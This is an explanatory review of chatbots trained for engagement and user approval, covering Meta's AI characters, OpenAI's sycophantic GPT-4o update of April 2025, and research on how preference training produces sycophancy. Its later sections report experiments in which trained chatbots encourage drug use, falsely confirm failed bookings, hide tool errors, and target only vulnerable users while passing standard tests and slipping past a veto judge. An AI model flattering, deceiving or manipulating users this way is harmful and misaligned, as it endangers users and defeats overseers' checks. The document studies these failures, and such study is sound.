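Meta uses automatic classifiers to screen characters, prompts and replies for safety, and testers try to provoke harmful replies before each release. The researchers do not report how often harmful replies still got through. Common Sense Media (2025), an organisation that assesses media and technology for families, tested Meta's AI companions in August 2025 and found that they readily promoted self-harm, eating disorders and other dangers. It recommended that nobody under 18 use Meta AI. The assessment covered Meta's AI products more broadly, so it does not show how much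 engagement training contributed to these problems.

Some of the extra engagement probably came from a better product. The team reduced endless repetitive replies by 57.8%. It also found that the reward model gave higher scores to English replies even when users wrote in Hindi, and corrected this with new training data. Between versions 13 and 15, the share of replies to Hindi speakers that were in the right language rose from 62% to 86%, which gave more of these users a good reason to keep talking.

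More conversation can also be a bad sign. In Stanford Law School's *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta’s AI Chatbot Policies*, one contributor thinks companions can be valuable, but argues that companies that profit from the time people spend with a companion have a dangerous incentive to make it addictive. The contributor considers time spent a likely key indicator of unhealthy use. On this view, a 19% rise in depth should prompt a closer look at the heaviest users.

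The evidence on well-being so far is suggestive at most. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) measured people's well-being and their engagement with companion chatbots at two points in time. People who used the chatbots more intensively at the start tended to do so later too, and this sustained use was associated with lower well-being. The indirect associations were small, with coefficients of −0.02 to −0.03, and early use had no significant direct association with later well-being. People may also have turned to a chatbot because they felt worse.

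Meta's A/B tests avoid that problem by assigning users at random, so a survey of both groups would have given stronger evidence. A week is short for such effects, but some users could have stayed in their groups for longer.

Automatic detection of unhealthy reliance is another possibility, though it is still imperfect. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) tested how well language models detect signs of risk in companion chats. One sign was emotional distress after a conflict. A combination of three models found 44% to 67% of these cases, depending on the prompt, and at least 83% of the cases it flagged were correct. The detection rates are all multiples of one ninth, so the test may have included only nine such cases.

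### Meta's characters after version 15

Meta has since restricted the characters, mainly in response to concerns about children. The Decoder's *Meta shuts down AI character access for minors* reports that an internal document became public in the summer of 2025, showing that company guidelines had allowed chatbots to have romantic or "sensual" conversations with minors. Meta then said its chatbots would no longer discuss sensitive topics with teenagers.

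In January 2026, Meta went further and announced that teenagers would lose access to the characters until a new version was ready. The Independent's *Meta pauses teen access to AI characters* reports that this included users who claimed to be adults but whom Meta's software classified as teenagers. Teenagers could still use the Meta AI assistant. The pause protects them from any behavior the characters learned through training for engagement, but it doesn't help adults who have come to rely on a character.

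Fortune (2025) reported that from 16 December 2025 Meta would also use people's conversations with Meta AI to choose the ads and recommendations they see, and that the only way to opt out was to stop using the assistant. A longer conversation then gives Meta more information for targeting ads, as well as keeping the user in the app.

On 10 August 2026, Meta announced that people could no longer create or edit characters in AI Studio because it was focusing on products built with its newer Muse Spark model. Existing characters remain available and are moving to newer models. Meta did not say in the announcement whether it will train those models for engagement too.

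## ChatGPT's sycophantic update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Unlike version 12 of Meta's characters, the update had done well in its A/B test, and OpenAI recognised how serious its sycophancy was only after the release. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gave a short explanation within days, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave more detail about training and testing on 2 May.

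### Four days in April

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it had decided the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

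Users complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. As a joke, one of them proposed opening a cafe that would serve soggy cereal, and ChatGPT answered that the plan had potential, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). This New York Times investigation is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI itself said the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

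The rollback did not entirely remove the sycophancy. OpenAI replaced the April update, which employees called HH, with the late March version, GG. OpenAI described GG as more balanced, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included GG. OpenAI kept GG because it did not want to lose the March gains in maths, science and coding. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, though we can't tell from this count how many of the crises the chatbot caused. Some families have sued.

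### Why the tests looked good

OpenAI says it runs several checks before a release. Offline evaluations score the model on prepared tasks in areas such as maths, coding and chat. Safety evaluations mostly look for harms that a malicious user could cause, along with poor answers on subjects such as suicide. Experts also chat with the model, and a small number of users try it in an A/B test.

None of the required checks measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's written rules for its models discourage it. An update can make a model both better at algebra and more flattering, so good scores on the other tests could not rule out sycophancy.

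The A/B test compared thumbs ratings, preferences between replies shown side by side, and patterns of use. The update had also added thumbs ratings to the training reward, so the test could show that training had succeeded in pleasing users, but not whether the replies they liked were good for them.

Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI says that their hands-on testing did not explicitly cover sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The company launched the update anyway because the users who tried it had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

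Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a more critical account. Four employees told them that people preferred HH's replies and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and three employees said the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts may be true if the formal tests left out sycophancy but staff discussed it anyway. In that case, some people at OpenAI had identified the problem before launch, and the company gave more weight to the A/B results.

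It is harder to explain why people liked HH in the test but complained about it in public. They may have enjoyed the first compliments and then tired of them. OpenAI similarly says it focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The people who complained may also have been a minority, but OpenAI has not published figures that would settle this.

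Lambert argues that the update was a training and evaluation error, not an attempt to keep people hooked. People who train chatbots' behaviour at several AI companies told him that retention "isn't remotely on their radar". However, the reporters found that by April 2025 the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for ChatGPT's product team. This measure could affect how the released model behaved without anyone training on it, because OpenAI's engineers had made many candidate versions, tested a handful on users and released the one that did best. This resembles best-of-N sampling, applied to whole models instead of single replies.

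### How a new reward can change the winner

OpenAI first trains its models to imitate good example replies, then applies reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's rules, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

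A small example shows how this could happen. The earlier user with a business plan gives a thumbs-up to a candid reply with probability 0.6 and to a flattering one with probability 0.7. Suppose the primary reward is 0.80 for the candid reply and 0.74 for the flattering one. The developer adds the thumbs-up probability with a weight of 0.4, so the totals become 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 1.04 and 0.74 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 1.02. Suppose another change to the training adds 0.03 to the flattering reply's reward. The last column assumes that the two replies start out equally likely and that β, the strength of the KL penalty, is 0.05.

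| Reward | Candid reply | Flattering reply | Share of flattering replies after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary only | 0.80 | 0.74 | 23% |
| Primary and thumbs | 1.04 | 1.02 | 40% |
| Primary and the other change | 0.80 | 0.77 | 35% |
| All three | 1.04 | 1.05 | 55% |

The candid reply wins with either change alone but loses when the developer makes both. This fits OpenAI's account that each change looked beneficial on its own but that together they may have caused the sycophancy. Either change alone would still have increased flattery by at least half, but only a test that counted flattering replies would have revealed the increase.

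The primary reward's scores are the same in every row, but it loses influence because the other terms also distinguish between the replies. It scores the candid reply 0.06 higher, while thumbs scores the flattering one 0.1 higher, so if thumbs is the only added reward, the flattering reply gets the higher total once the weight on thumbs exceeds 0.6. If the primary reward's gap were only 0.01, a weight just above 0.1 would be enough. Thumbs would therefore have the most effect where the primary reward scores the replies almost equally, perhaps on personal questions with no agreed answer, so scores in maths and coding could stay high while advice got worse.

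Lambert suggests that the policy over-optimised a reward model trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI instead emphasises that user feedback can favour more agreeable replies. The A/B result fits OpenAI's explanation better, because a policy that merely exploited a reward model's errors should not have pleased real users. The result isn't conclusive, since the update contained other changes that people may have liked.

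OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and published no experiment that isolated the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down reward. It could have trained a version with every change except that reward and compared how often that version and the released update flattered users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries later reported that OpenAI had reached a firmer conclusion internally, that the training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked, but they cited no measurements.

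It is also unclear how new the use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was. In its first post, OpenAI describes teaching its models with such feedback as if this were normal practice. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post about OpenAI's second account, Willison (2025) was surprised that the company seemed to have only just begun using the ratings this way after collecting them for a couple of years. OpenAI also found that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

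### What people's preferences reward

Researchers had reason to expect this problem before 2025. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) examined 15,000 pairs of replies from a dataset that Anthropic had collected to train its models. For each pair, GPT-4 judged how the replies differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views. The researchers used these features to predict which reply the human judge had chosen, and were right for 71.3% of the pairs they had held back for testing.

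Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which reply people preferred, although they also tended to prefer truthful replies. All else equal, no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, but training can magnify an effect of that size. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 56% preference corresponds to a reward gap of 0.24. At β = 0.1, training on that gap would multiply the odds of the agreeable reply by about 11.

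The researchers also wrote prompts based on 266 misconceptions. In each prompt, a user states the false belief and asks for a comment. A preference model, the kind of reward model Anthropic had used to train Claude 2, scored a persuasive sycophantic reply above a plain correction 95% of the time. The plain corrections gave no explanation, so this figure partly reflects a preference for fuller answers. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, the model usually preferred it. But on the hardest misconceptions, it chose the sycophantic reply 45% of the time.

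Crowd workers, who could not look anything up, also tended to prefer the correction that came with an explanation, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. Because the workers did not necessarily hold the false beliefs themselves, Sharma and colleagues expected their judgments to be more reliable.

The researchers used another preference model to pick each sycophantic reply from 4,096 attempts, which made the replies unusually persuasive. The experiment is therefore closer to a test of a highly capable sycophantic chatbot than of an ordinary one.

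As Anthropic trained Claude 2 on these preferences with reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to tailor its feedback to what the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes. But using the preference model from that training to pick the best of up to 32 replies reduced two of the three measured forms of sycophancy.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, help to explain why the direction can vary. Suppose that before training the policy agrees with a user's false belief with probability *p*. Let *r̄* be the average reward for replies of each kind. Under a strong KL penalty, their result gives, in the notation used here,

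$$\text{change in agreement}\approx\frac{p(1-p)}{\beta}\left(\bar r_{\text{agree}}-\bar r_{\text{correct}}\right)$$

Sycophancy rises if agreeing replies receive higher rewards on average than corrections, and falls if they receive lower ones. The shift is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the model agrees, so a model that agrees half the time will shift about 13 times as far as one that agrees 2% of the time. With a weaker penalty, a few agreeing replies with very high scores can increase sycophancy even if corrections score higher on average. In experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that agreeing replies often received higher rewards, and that this changed the policy's behaviour in every configuration they tried.

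### How much preference training adds

More recently, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) questioned whether preference training is the main source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, they tested three families of open models, with three to eight billion parameters, after each stage of training. Three separate tests measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer under pressure, how often it agreed with the user's opinions, and how often it validated users or avoided challenging them when giving advice. The table averages the three families' scores, and higher numbers mean more sycophancy.

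| Stage | Abandons a correct answer | Agrees with opinions | Sycophantic advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, trained to predict text | 67.8% | 71.7% | 47.2% |
| After imitating example replies | 54.9% | 85.4% | 78.3% |
| After preference training | 52.3% | 88.5% | 78.6% |
| Final release | 52.1% | 92.9% | 78.4% |

Sycophantic advice rose by 31 points when the models learned to imitate example replies, but barely rose during preference training. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 points on average. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers should start by examining the example replies they choose.

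These models learned from pairs of preferred and rejected replies, not from ratings by their own users, so the study does not test what OpenAI did in April. A small average effect also does not rule out a large one when a developer gives approval too much weight.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of models from five lineages on multiple-choice questions and found that different kinds of sycophancy arise at different stages of training. Even the base models shifted towards a wrong answer when the prompt claimed it was right, and they shifted further if the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. Base models mostly kept their answer when a user simply objected, but every version with later training gave way more often.

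This appears to conflict with the first column of the table, where base models gave way most often, but the tests differ. Yang and colleagues' objections escalated to include reasons and citations, while the plain objection in the other study gave no reason or alternative.

Yao and colleagues also point out that counting changed answers mixes up how much a user's claim influences a model with how confident the model already was. If a claim shifts the log-odds by 1.5 towards the wrong answer in two models, one that favoured the right answer by 1 will switch and one that favoured it by 3 will not, although the claim influenced both equally. Later training often makes models more confident, which can hide how much they still defer to the user.

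Together, these studies suggest that the thumbs reward more likely strengthened an existing tendency than created one. OpenAI also wrote that user feedback had probably amplified the shift, and GG was already too agreeable before HH replaced it.

### New launch rules and an old metric

After the rollback, OpenAI said that problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, could block a release just as other safety risks can. It committed to acting on testers' impressions even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to consider trials with volunteers before some launches, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. Under these rules, the testers' doubts about HH could have stopped the launch, though OpenAI would still decide how much doubt was enough.

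OpenAI also planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Whether this would help depends on how the company measures it. If employees' accounts are right, people returned to HH more often than to the other candidates, so a measure based on return visits might also have favoured the sycophantic version.

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) said the company cared less about time spent than about whether people had done what they came to do. ChatGPT began suggesting breaks during long sessions. But OpenAI also said it watches whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that the product is useful. It argued that its interests match its users' because people who get real help will keep subscribing. However, a renewed subscription, like a return visit to Chai, can reflect dependence as well as real help.

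Two months later, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. He wrote that the newer, safer version was not connecting with users. One accompanying goal was to increase daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. This shows that return visits remained a business target, but not that OpenAI trained its models on retention.

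### Testing for emotional reliance

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, and OpenAI said it was less sycophantic and better at avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance. In October, OpenAI described further changes in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) and added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models. It defines unhealthy reliance as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, obligations or wellbeing. It estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed possible signs of heightened attachment, which would be about 1.2 million people if ChatGPT had the 800 million weekly users that the Times reported.

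On more than 1,000 difficult conversations, the August version of GPT-5 met OpenAI's standard for reliance 50% of the time and the October version 97%. OpenAI reports that it used language models to grade the replies, checking for content its policies disallow. In a separate review of 507 replies, mental health experts found 42% fewer undesirable answers from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. Experts reviewing replies across all the mental health categories agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

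OpenAI made these measurements using its own definitions. It chose the conversations for their difficulty, so a 50% score does not mean that half of ordinary replies were bad. The scores are useful for comparing versions, but they measure only what ChatGPT writes, not how it affects users. For example, a lonely user whom ChatGPT encourages to see friends may still spend every evening with the chatbot.

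Outside evaluations suggest some improvement. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. An MIT lab that had previously worked with OpenAI found that GPT-5 handled simulated crises much better but still struggled when users said they felt addicted to chatbots.

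Neither comparison gives a general score for sycophancy. Yang and colleagues' final models agreed with users' opinions about 93% of the time, so some recent open models are still sycophantic. Those models are much smaller than ChatGPT's, and their scores are a poor guide to how ChatGPT behaves now.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, some users called the new model cold and said they had lost a friend. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). A commenter from Japan, quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), compared GPT-4o to a friend and said of its loss, "I cried all morning."

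Attachment was only part of the protest. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the #Keep4o campaign. About 27% expressed a relationship with the model, such as companionship, and 6.3% combined this with practical dependence. Other users objected that OpenAI had disrupted their work without notice or taken away their choice of model. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) examined about 57,000 posts and classed 15% as mainly about experiences with GPT-4o and almost 10% as about users' rights and the governance of AI. These figures describe the campaign rather than ChatGPT's users in general, because people who post under a protest hashtag are not typical users.

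On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, partly because most people could not choose it without paying. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of daily users, so this was still hundreds of thousands of people. Some protested again, which Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), reporting for Fortune, attributed partly to the newer model's colder personality. Developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface.

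The protests do not show whether GPT-4o was good for the people who missed it. Someone may grieve for a chatbot that helped them through a bad year or one that gradually replaced their friends. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites one researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its removal, which would make their attachment a safety concern. That is possible, but it does not justify dismissing a user who preferred GPT-4o for writing fiction.

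OpenAI says the demand for GPT-4o's warmth shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT sounds. Complaints from vocal users had made the company withdraw a flattering model in April, then pushed it towards a warmer one from August. The choice of tone suits people who simply dislike a cold assistant, but a user who relies on ChatGPT for reassurance can now ask for more warmth, and will probably rate the result highly.

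## Training language models on simulated users

OpenAI changed several parts of GPT-4o's training at once, so outsiders cannot tell how much the thumbs ratings contributed to its sycophancy. An experiment could isolate the effect of the ratings, but running it on real users would expose some of them to a chatbot that the researchers expect to become harmful. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) used language models to play the users instead. They started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small chatbot that Meta had already trained to avoid harmful advice, and rewarded it only for pleasing the simulated users.

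### Four kinds of conversation

The researchers chose situations where they expected this training to cause harm. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, wrote roughly 128,000 conversation openings, and no training run used the same one twice.

In the therapy conversations, a user tells a therapy chatbot about a problem such as gambling, smoking, theft or violence. The chatbot also receives notes on the user's age, job, history and character, much like the memory feature of a commercial assistant. In the booking conversations, a user wants to book a flight, hotel room, restaurant table or event ticket, but the booking tool always returns an error that only the chatbot can see. In the advice conversations, the user is undecided about doing something risky, such as trying online bingo or skipping medication. In the political conversations, a user with liberal, conservative, socialist or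 alt-right views asks a leading question.

The therapy and political conversations end after one reply from the chatbot, and the others after two. After the first reply in the advice conversations, another model estimates how likely the user is to take the risky step, and the program draws the outcome at random. Users who take the step report that they enjoyed it, which tends to raise their rating of the chatbot's next reply.

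### One round of training

A language model also supplies the ratings. It receives a description of the user and scores each reply from 1 to 10 as that user would. The reward is the average of all ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. If the model gives 8 a probability of 60% and 9 a probability of 40%, the reward is 8.4.

A real operator would have thumbs ratings rather than scores. To imitate these ratings, the researchers label the highest-scoring sixteenth of conversations thumbs-up and the lowest-scoring sixteenth thumbs-down, and discard the rest. A batch of 160 conversations gives ten of each.

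This selection helps training reinforce rare replies. Suppose one reply in a hundred mildly endorses what the user is tempted to do, and the simulated users like those replies best. A batch of 160 replies contains 1.6 of them on average, and nearly all of these will be among the ten thumbs-up examples. Their share therefore rises from 1% of the batch to about 16% of the thumbs-up examples.

The chatbot then learns from the labelled replies through Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024. KTO learns directly from single replies marked good or bad, without pairs or a separate reward model. For each labelled reply, it measures how much more probable the reply has become under the new policy than under the reference policy:

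$$h=\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}$$

Training then makes the following value as large as possible:

$$v=\begin{cases}\sigma\big(\beta(h-z)\big) & \text{for a thumbs-up}\\ \sigma\big(\beta(z-h)\big) & \text{for a thumbs-down}\end{cases}\qquad\text{where}\quad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

Here *z* is an estimate of the KL divergence between the two policies, which measures how far the policy has moved overall. Training pushes *h* up for thumbs-up replies and down for thumbs-down replies. The method is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and feel each further gain less. In KTO, *z* is the reference point, and the curve σ flattens as *h* moves away from it, which weakens the push. At β = 0.1, the value Williams and colleagues used, the push weakens slowly. If *h* exceeds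 *z* by the equivalent of a thousandfold increase in probability, the push is still 89% as strong as at the reference point.

The researchers trained the chatbot for one pass over the labelled replies, used the new version to hold the next batch of conversations, and repeated this until the ratings stopped rising. They do not think the results depend on KTO, because a simpler method that only imitated the highest-rated replies led to similar behaviour, though more slowly and less reliably.

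### What the chatbots learned

Williams and colleagues call users "gameable" if a chatbot can win their approval by harmful means. In their first therapy experiment, every user was gameable and rewarded the chatbot for encouraging what they were tempted to do. The researchers trained a separate chatbot for each of four kinds of conversation, and average ratings rose in all of them.

| Conversations | Before training | After training | What the chatbot came to do |
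|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy, all users vulnerable | 4.30 | 8.61 | Encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking | 2.91 | 8.28 | Report failed bookings as successful |
| Advice | 8.35 | 9.50 | Play down the risks |
| Political | 6.76 | 9.62 | Agree with extreme views |

In a therapy conversation, a chef who had survived an overdose asked about taking heroin before a food critic's visit, and the trained chatbot called it a great idea. When a couple wanted a table for their anniversary, the chatbot cheerfully confirmed a booking that did not exist. In the advice conversations, it told a transplant patient that missing one dose of an anti-rejection drug would probably make little difference.

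The original chatbot gave some problematic replies in the advice conversations and almost none elsewhere, but harmful replies spread within a few rounds. The size of the rating gain is a poor measure of the harm, since ratings in the advice conversations rose by little more than a point while the share of users who took the risky step rose greatly.

Some of the behaviour carried over to tasks the chatbots had not been trained on. The chatbot trained on advice also reported failed bookings as successful, and its average booking rating was 7.68, compared with 2.91 for the original. Training on bookings did not have the same effect in therapy, where vulnerable users rated the chatbot lower than the original. Harmful behaviour also increased when the researchers trained Google's Gemma 2 models, so the results are less likely to be specific to one small model, although even the largest Gemma 2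 model, with 27 billion parameters, is fairly small for a chatbot.

The researchers also tested a therapy chatbot trained on a population in which 10% of users were vulnerable. It had not written out any reasoning during training, but they now asked it to do so before each reply. Its reasoning almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user. For one test, they wrote a profile stating that thousands of doctors were certain methamphetamine would kill this particular user. Only one of 20 responses advised against taking the drug.

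These passages are weak evidence that the chatbot intended to manipulate anyone, because written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrived at its reply. The researchers had also used what they call a very extreme prompt to make it explain its motives. But most of the reasoning expressed concern for the user, so an operator would have trouble catching such behaviour by reading it.

### When two users in a hundred are vulnerable

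Because not every person in therapy wants encouragement to relapse, Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with mixed populations, in which as few as 2% of users were vulnerable. The rest gave high ratings when the chatbot advised them against the harmful behaviour. The notes on vulnerable users implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, while the notes on the others described them as independent.

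After training, the chatbot behaved well with most users and harmfully with the vulnerable ones. The researchers showed this with two versions of a restaurant owner who had shouted at his staff and his wife. When the notes described him as willing to explore the causes of his anger, the chatbot offered to help him do so. When the notes described him as believing the chatbot's advice was infallible, it blamed his family and staff and told him to shout at them more.

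The ratings show why this is advantageous. The last column gives the average rating for a population in which 2% of users are vulnerable, calculated from the paper's averages for the two groups.

| Chatbot | Vulnerable users | Other users | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.30 | 6.79 | 6.74 |
| Trained with 2% vulnerable | 6.50 | 7.14 | 7.13 |
| Trained with only vulnerable users | 8.61 | 1.42 | 1.56 |

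The chatbot trained on the mixed population scores better than the original with both groups, whereas one that encouraged everyone's worst impulses would score terribly. Its ratings from vulnerable users rose by 2.2 points, but because they are only 2% of the population, this added just 0.04 to the average. Almost nine-tenths of the overall gain came from the other users, whom it had learned to serve better. An operator who looked at the average would see a real improvement and have no reason to suspect that the chatbot was encouraging vulnerable users' worst impulses.

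Training can pursue a gain as small as 0.04 because, in the exact solution to the standard training objective, the best policy for each prompt depends only on the rewards for replies to that prompt. If the prompt includes notes on the user, the share of users with similar notes does not appear in the formula. In practice, the chatbot still needs enough examples to learn to treat these users differently. A blog post about the experiments, also titled *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, reports that vulnerable users received almost the same amount of harmful advice whatever their share of the population. The post suggests that the number of examples matters more than the percentage. On a service with 500 million users, 2% would be ten million people.

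The chatbot also has to be able to tell the groups apart. Based on the table, an encouraging reply gains 4.31 points over the original chatbot's reply if the user is vulnerable and loses 5.37 if not. It therefore pays on average only when the probability that the user is vulnerable exceeds

$$\frac{5.37}{4.31+5.37}\approx 55\%$$

If 2% of users are vulnerable, a clue has to be about 61 times as common among them as among other users to raise the probability that a user is vulnerable to about 55%. A note that in effect describes the user as gullible can easily be that strong a clue, but an ordinary conversation may not be.

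Williams and colleagues tested less obvious clues to vulnerability, but in populations where half the users were vulnerable. In one test, the only difference was that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the chatbot learned to target the vulnerable users faster than it had with notes about gullibility. It made more mistakes when the clues were subtle differences in wording or appeared only in the user's second message, giving harmful replies in about 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with others.

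Clues of that strength might not be enough for a chatbot to target vulnerable users when few users are vulnerable. If 2% of users are vulnerable, and a clue appears with 75% of them and 20% of other users, then someone who shows it has only a 7% chance of being vulnerable, so the chatbot would earn a higher rating on average by behaving well. The experiments therefore give good evidence that a chatbot can target a small minority it can identify clearly, but not that it could pick one out from faint hints.

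Security researchers use the term "backdoor" for hidden behaviour that a particular cue triggers, and they normally assume that an attacker put it there. Here, ordinary ratings created one without an attacker. Annotators are harder for a chatbot to exploit in this way because it usually has no information about the person who will judge its reply. It can learn only what pleases annotators on average, unless they also write the messages and reveal something about themselves.

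### Two attempted remedies

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety data into every round of training. They used two public collections of replies that annotators had compared, and labelled the better replies thumbs-up and the worse ones thumbs-down. This reduced harm slightly in some settings but had little effect in therapy conversations, even when safety data made up 75% of the training examples. This was probably because the safety prompts did not resemble the therapy conversations, so the chatbot could learn to answer them well without changing what it told vulnerable users.

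Their other remedy was a veto, in which GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, removed conversations it rated as harmful before the chatbot trained on them. The researchers tried giving it a short instruction, a long list of principles, or a five-point scale of harm with a cut-off at 2. They also tried turning the vetoed replies into thumbs-down examples instead of discarding them. The veto often reduced harm, but no version was clearly the best, and using the five-point scale with the thumbs-down examples did not give the benefits of both.

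In the therapy and political conversations, the judge removed most of the harmful replies, but the chatbot still learned to produce them. The blog post suggests that the chatbot learned from differences among the milder replies that remained. Suppose encouragement runs from grade 0 to grade 5, and the judge removes every reply above grade 2 from the training data. If training doubles the odds of grade 1 over grade 0, and of grade 2 over grade 1, it may also double the odds at each higher step. The odds of grade 5 over grade 0 would then rise 32-fold.

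The judge eventually vetoed close to 100% of therapy conversations, which would have clearly warned any operator who tracked the veto rate. The judge could also have blocked those replies, but the service would then have had almost nothing to send.

The veto failed differently in the booking conversations. It stopped the chatbot from inventing successful bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead. One user wanted a film festival pass but worried about reading subtitles for several films. When the booking tool failed, the chatbot didn't mention the error. It agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film or a trailer before buying a pass.

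That advice is sensible on its own, and the judge often let such replies through, even though the researchers had told it that users could not see the tool's errors and that hiding them counted as deception. The new behaviour may be harder for users to detect than the old one, because someone who decides to stay at home may never learn that the tool failed, whereas someone with a false booking finds out on arrival. In the advice conversations, the judge also missed many replies that nudged users towards the risky step.

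### Why standard tests missed the harm

The researchers gave their trained chatbots three existing tests, two of sycophancy by Sharma and colleagues and one of toxic language. The first sycophancy test measures how much a chatbot's accuracy on quiz questions changes when the user suggests which answer is right or wrong. The second measures how much its feedback on a piece of work changes when the user claims to like it, dislike it or have written it. In the toxicity test, the chatbot completes each unfinished sentence 25 times, and the score is the share of sentences with at least one toxic completion. Higher scores are worse on all three tests.

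| Chatbot | Quiz answers | Feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users vulnerable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% vulnerable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy, with safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Political | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

Training on a population of vulnerable users, or on political conversations, made two of the three scores worse. But the chatbot that targeted 2% of its users and the one that invented bookings scored about the same as the original. The chatbot trained with safety data mixed in still gave vulnerable users harmful advice, yet it scored better than the original on all three tests. The safety data therefore backfired in one respect, by making a harmful chatbot look safer than the original.

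The tests contain nothing that would trigger the targeted behaviour. In the comments on the blog post, one of the researchers guessed that adding the notes on a vulnerable user to every test question would make the scores much worse. He also thought an operator could afford to run tests with each user's stored memory occasionally, though he expected this to miss some harmful behaviour.

A language model that reads the training conversations could catch the overt cases, as the judge did in the therapy setting. But only the developer has those conversations, so an outside auditor with access only to the finished chatbot would have to guess which users to imitate.

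### When changing the user pays

Most of these chatbots exploited what the simulated users already liked. A chatbot could also earn reward by changing what its users like. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, set out a theory of when training favours this. They let the reward depend on θ, the person's current state of mind, which includes their beliefs, emotions and preferences. If people judge each interaction as it happens, a system that maximises the sum over *H* interactions maximises

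$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

where *s* is the situation, *a* is the system's action, and θ_t is the person's state of mind at time *t*. The system's actions can affect θ as well as *s*, so it may gain by moving people into a state of mind in which they give higher ratings.

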